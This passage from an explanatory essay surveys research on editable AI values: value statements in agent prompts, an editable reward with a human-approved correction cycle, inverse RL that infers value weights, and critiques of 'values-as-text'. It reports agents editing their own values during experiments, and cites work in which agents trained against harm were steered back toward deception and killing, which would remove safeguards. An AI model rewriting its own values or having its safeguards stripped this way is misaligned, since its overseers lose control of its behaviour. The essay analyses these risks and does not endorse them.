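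This is good evidence that a short text can change behaviour without retraining, but these values are closer to working styles than to ethics. The openness statement included an instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" over a safe small change, so it is unsurprising that the agent wrote bolder programs. The effect also depended on how much freedom agents had. In the game 2048, the gap between the best and worst groups was 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, and 0.70 when they could only tune a fixed one.

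Liang and colleagues also rewrote the openness statement as a set of rules, a concern for outcomes, or a description of character. All three versions were intended to express the same disposition, but they scored lower than the original, two of them significantly. With Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, openness had no advantage over conservation. The same sentence may therefore produce different priorities in different models.

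In another variation, the agents could edit their own values in every round. On the polygon task, the spread between groups shrank to about a third of its size, as the openness agents' scores fell and the conservation agents' scores rose. Most edited statements became specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. The main experiment avoided this by restoring the original statement each round.

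### A separate reward that people can edit

In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) coin the term "alignment waste" for safety training that developers can neither transfer to a new model nor correct without retraining. They blame methods that learn the reward and the policy together. This criticism applies more to DPO than to RLHF, since a company that uses RLHF can keep the reward model and use it to train another model.

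Their remedy is to learn the reward directly from examples of expert behaviour, without training an agent at the same time. A model gives each situation s a score L(s) for how closely it resembles the examples, and a separate function g turns this into the reward:

R(s) = g(L(s)).

Suppose two situations score 0.9 and 0.4. If g leaves the scores unchanged, those are the rewards. If an expert wants to penalise unusual behaviour more, g could square the scores, making the rewards 0.81 and 0.16 without changing the model that produced the scores. For local faults, people could add corrective examples or a patch. They could also edit the scoring network's parameters, but Malomgré and Simoens warn that this can destroy other things the network has learned.

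The proposed Alignment Flywheel is a repeating cycle of checks. Automated attackers search for situations that receive the wrong reward, while other programs direct them to areas that nobody has examined. Grouping similar faults lets an expert correct many at once. Each correction must then withstand further attacks and pass tests on behaviour known to be good before a person approves it.

The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, and its only demonstration is a toy three-dimensional world in which the cycle finds and removes one wrongly high reward. It has no measurements of how well the method works on a language model or a robot. The paper also acknowledges a trade-off in the design. Simple methods that compare a situation with stored examples are easy to edit but cope badly with complex data, while deep networks handle complex data better but are harder to edit.

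Malomgré and Simoens suggest using the reward at inference time to reject bad options, which would avoid retraining a policy whenever the reward changes but would require scoring every option. They also suggest adding this reward to an agent's main reward through potential shaping. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, as we saw with the robot in the doorway, so it could speed up training but not correct a harmful main reward. For unsafe policies, they propose a hard penalty instead.

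A reward for resembling experts also has implicit values. If the experts in the examples neglect some patients, neglecting those patients will earn a high reward, and a better approach that none of the experts tried may earn a low one.

### Learning explicit values from behaviour

The designs so far assume that somebody can state the values or supply the weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to infer them in two steps in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). First, people compare pairs of runs on one value at a time, for example by judging which of two car journeys was more comfortable, and a network learns a reward for that value. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights on these rewards that best explain how a particular agent behaves. The result is a short list of weights, such as 0.67 for comfort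 and 0.33 for efficiency, that a person can read and edit.

The researchers tested this on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network. The learned rewards reproduced over 98% of the firefighting agents' preferences between pairs of runs and all of the driving agents' preferences. The driving result is less impressive because the network's inputs were the fuel use, comfort cost and travel time that defined the three values. The researchers also inferred the weights from the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. The method needs a list of values in advance, so it can't discover a priority that nobody has named.

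*Learning the Value Systems of Societies* extends the idea to groups. It sorts simulated agents by their preferences, learns one set of weights per group, and feeds these into a policy like the firefighter's. Its predictions matched 97% of the agents' overall preferences in the firefighter simulation and 91% in a driving one. The method assumes people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it, but real disputes about fairness or safety are often about what those values mean.

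### Numbers that look more exact than they are

A system with a weight of 0.36 on professionalism may behave exactly as it would with a weight of 0.30. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies* reports cases in which two groups had different weights, reflecting different preferences, yet received the same policy. A precise weight can also apply to something other than what its label names. In the driving simulation, the learned reward for comfort matched only 75% of the agents' judgements about comfort, so the weight on "comfort" was partly a weight on something else. ArmoRM's labelled scores had a similar problem.

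These are reasons to publish a weight with examples of the choices it leads to and the range of weights over which those choices stay the same. They don't justify hiding the weight, since a reader who sees 0.36 can at least ask what happens at 0.5.

### Text without a fixed structure

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects to written values for a different reason. It calls the current practice "values-as-text", in which developers write down principles without specifying what a value is or how values relate to one another, and rely on a language model to interpret them. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. All three fit the instruction, so the model's training determines which one it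 chooses.

Even when the value is written down, the trade-off that settles the case is still implicit. Edelman and colleagues add that such text is hard to debug. If a chatbot gives harmful advice, its developers can't easily tell whether the problem came from how it interpreted "helpful", "safe" or the combination. Adding "but be safe" might make it refuse all medical questions. Edelman and colleagues also fear that slogans will replace values, so that whoever controls the framing could capture the system.

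Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value and record the reasons for it. One existing method interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It records what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, such as whether the words are kind or supportive, rather than "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

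Edelman and colleagues are right that a principle on its own settles few cases. But a company can add structure to a text without a new theory of value. They exempt laws, which are also written in ordinary language, because law has precedents and procedures for interpretation. A policy could likewise come with worked examples, an order of priority for conflicts, and a public record of past decisions. The model would still have to interpret all of this, so tests like the one in *LPG* would still be necessary. Thick models of value also have a political problem, since whoever decides what counts as a genuine value can exclude an opponent's values.

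### Who holds the controls?

The table applies the four questions to the designs.

| Design | Can a person read the value? | Can it change without retraining? | Does behaviour follow? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with weights as input | The weights, but not always what they measure | Yes, among the values in training | In simulations, with jumps and gaps | Whoever enters the weights |
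| Merged models | Only the proportions | Yes, among existing copies | Each mixture needs testing | Whoever has all the copies |
| Steering with classifiers | The target and the strength | Yes | Yes in text games, at a high cost in points | Whoever runs the model |
| Constitution used in training | Yes | No | Only after retraining | The developer |
| Policy used at inference time | Yes | Yes | Often, but it depends on the model and wording | Whoever writes the policy |
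| Separate editable reward | Partly | The reward can, but a trained policy can't | Shown only in a toy world | Whoever maintains the reward |

Making values easy to change helps whoever is able to change them. Mujtaba and colleagues took agents that had been trained with a penalty for harm and steered them towards harm instead. Deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the levels of agents trained only for points. They present this as a useful way to undo mistaken training, and sometimes it would be. But the same method would also let somebody remove a safeguard without the data, computing or skill that retraining requires.

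The expense of retraining does little to stop a determined owner, since a company that wants a more manipulative chatbot can usually afford to retrain. Editable values mainly make changes faster and let more people make them. OpenAI lets anyone use and modify gpt-oss-safeguard, so a small forum can enforce its own rules without training a model. A government could just as easily write a policy that labels criticism of its leaders as dangerous.

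Some precautions work even if values are easy to change. Liang and colleagues' system kept the agent from rewriting its own values, and Malomgré and Simoens propose keeping every version of the reward and requiring a person to approve each edit. An operator could also set limits that its staff can't override and let users adjust the rest. These measures make it easier to find out who changed a value, but they leave the owner in charge. If the hospital algorithm had an editable weight on illness, patients would still depend on the manufacturer to change it, unless a regulator could order the edit.
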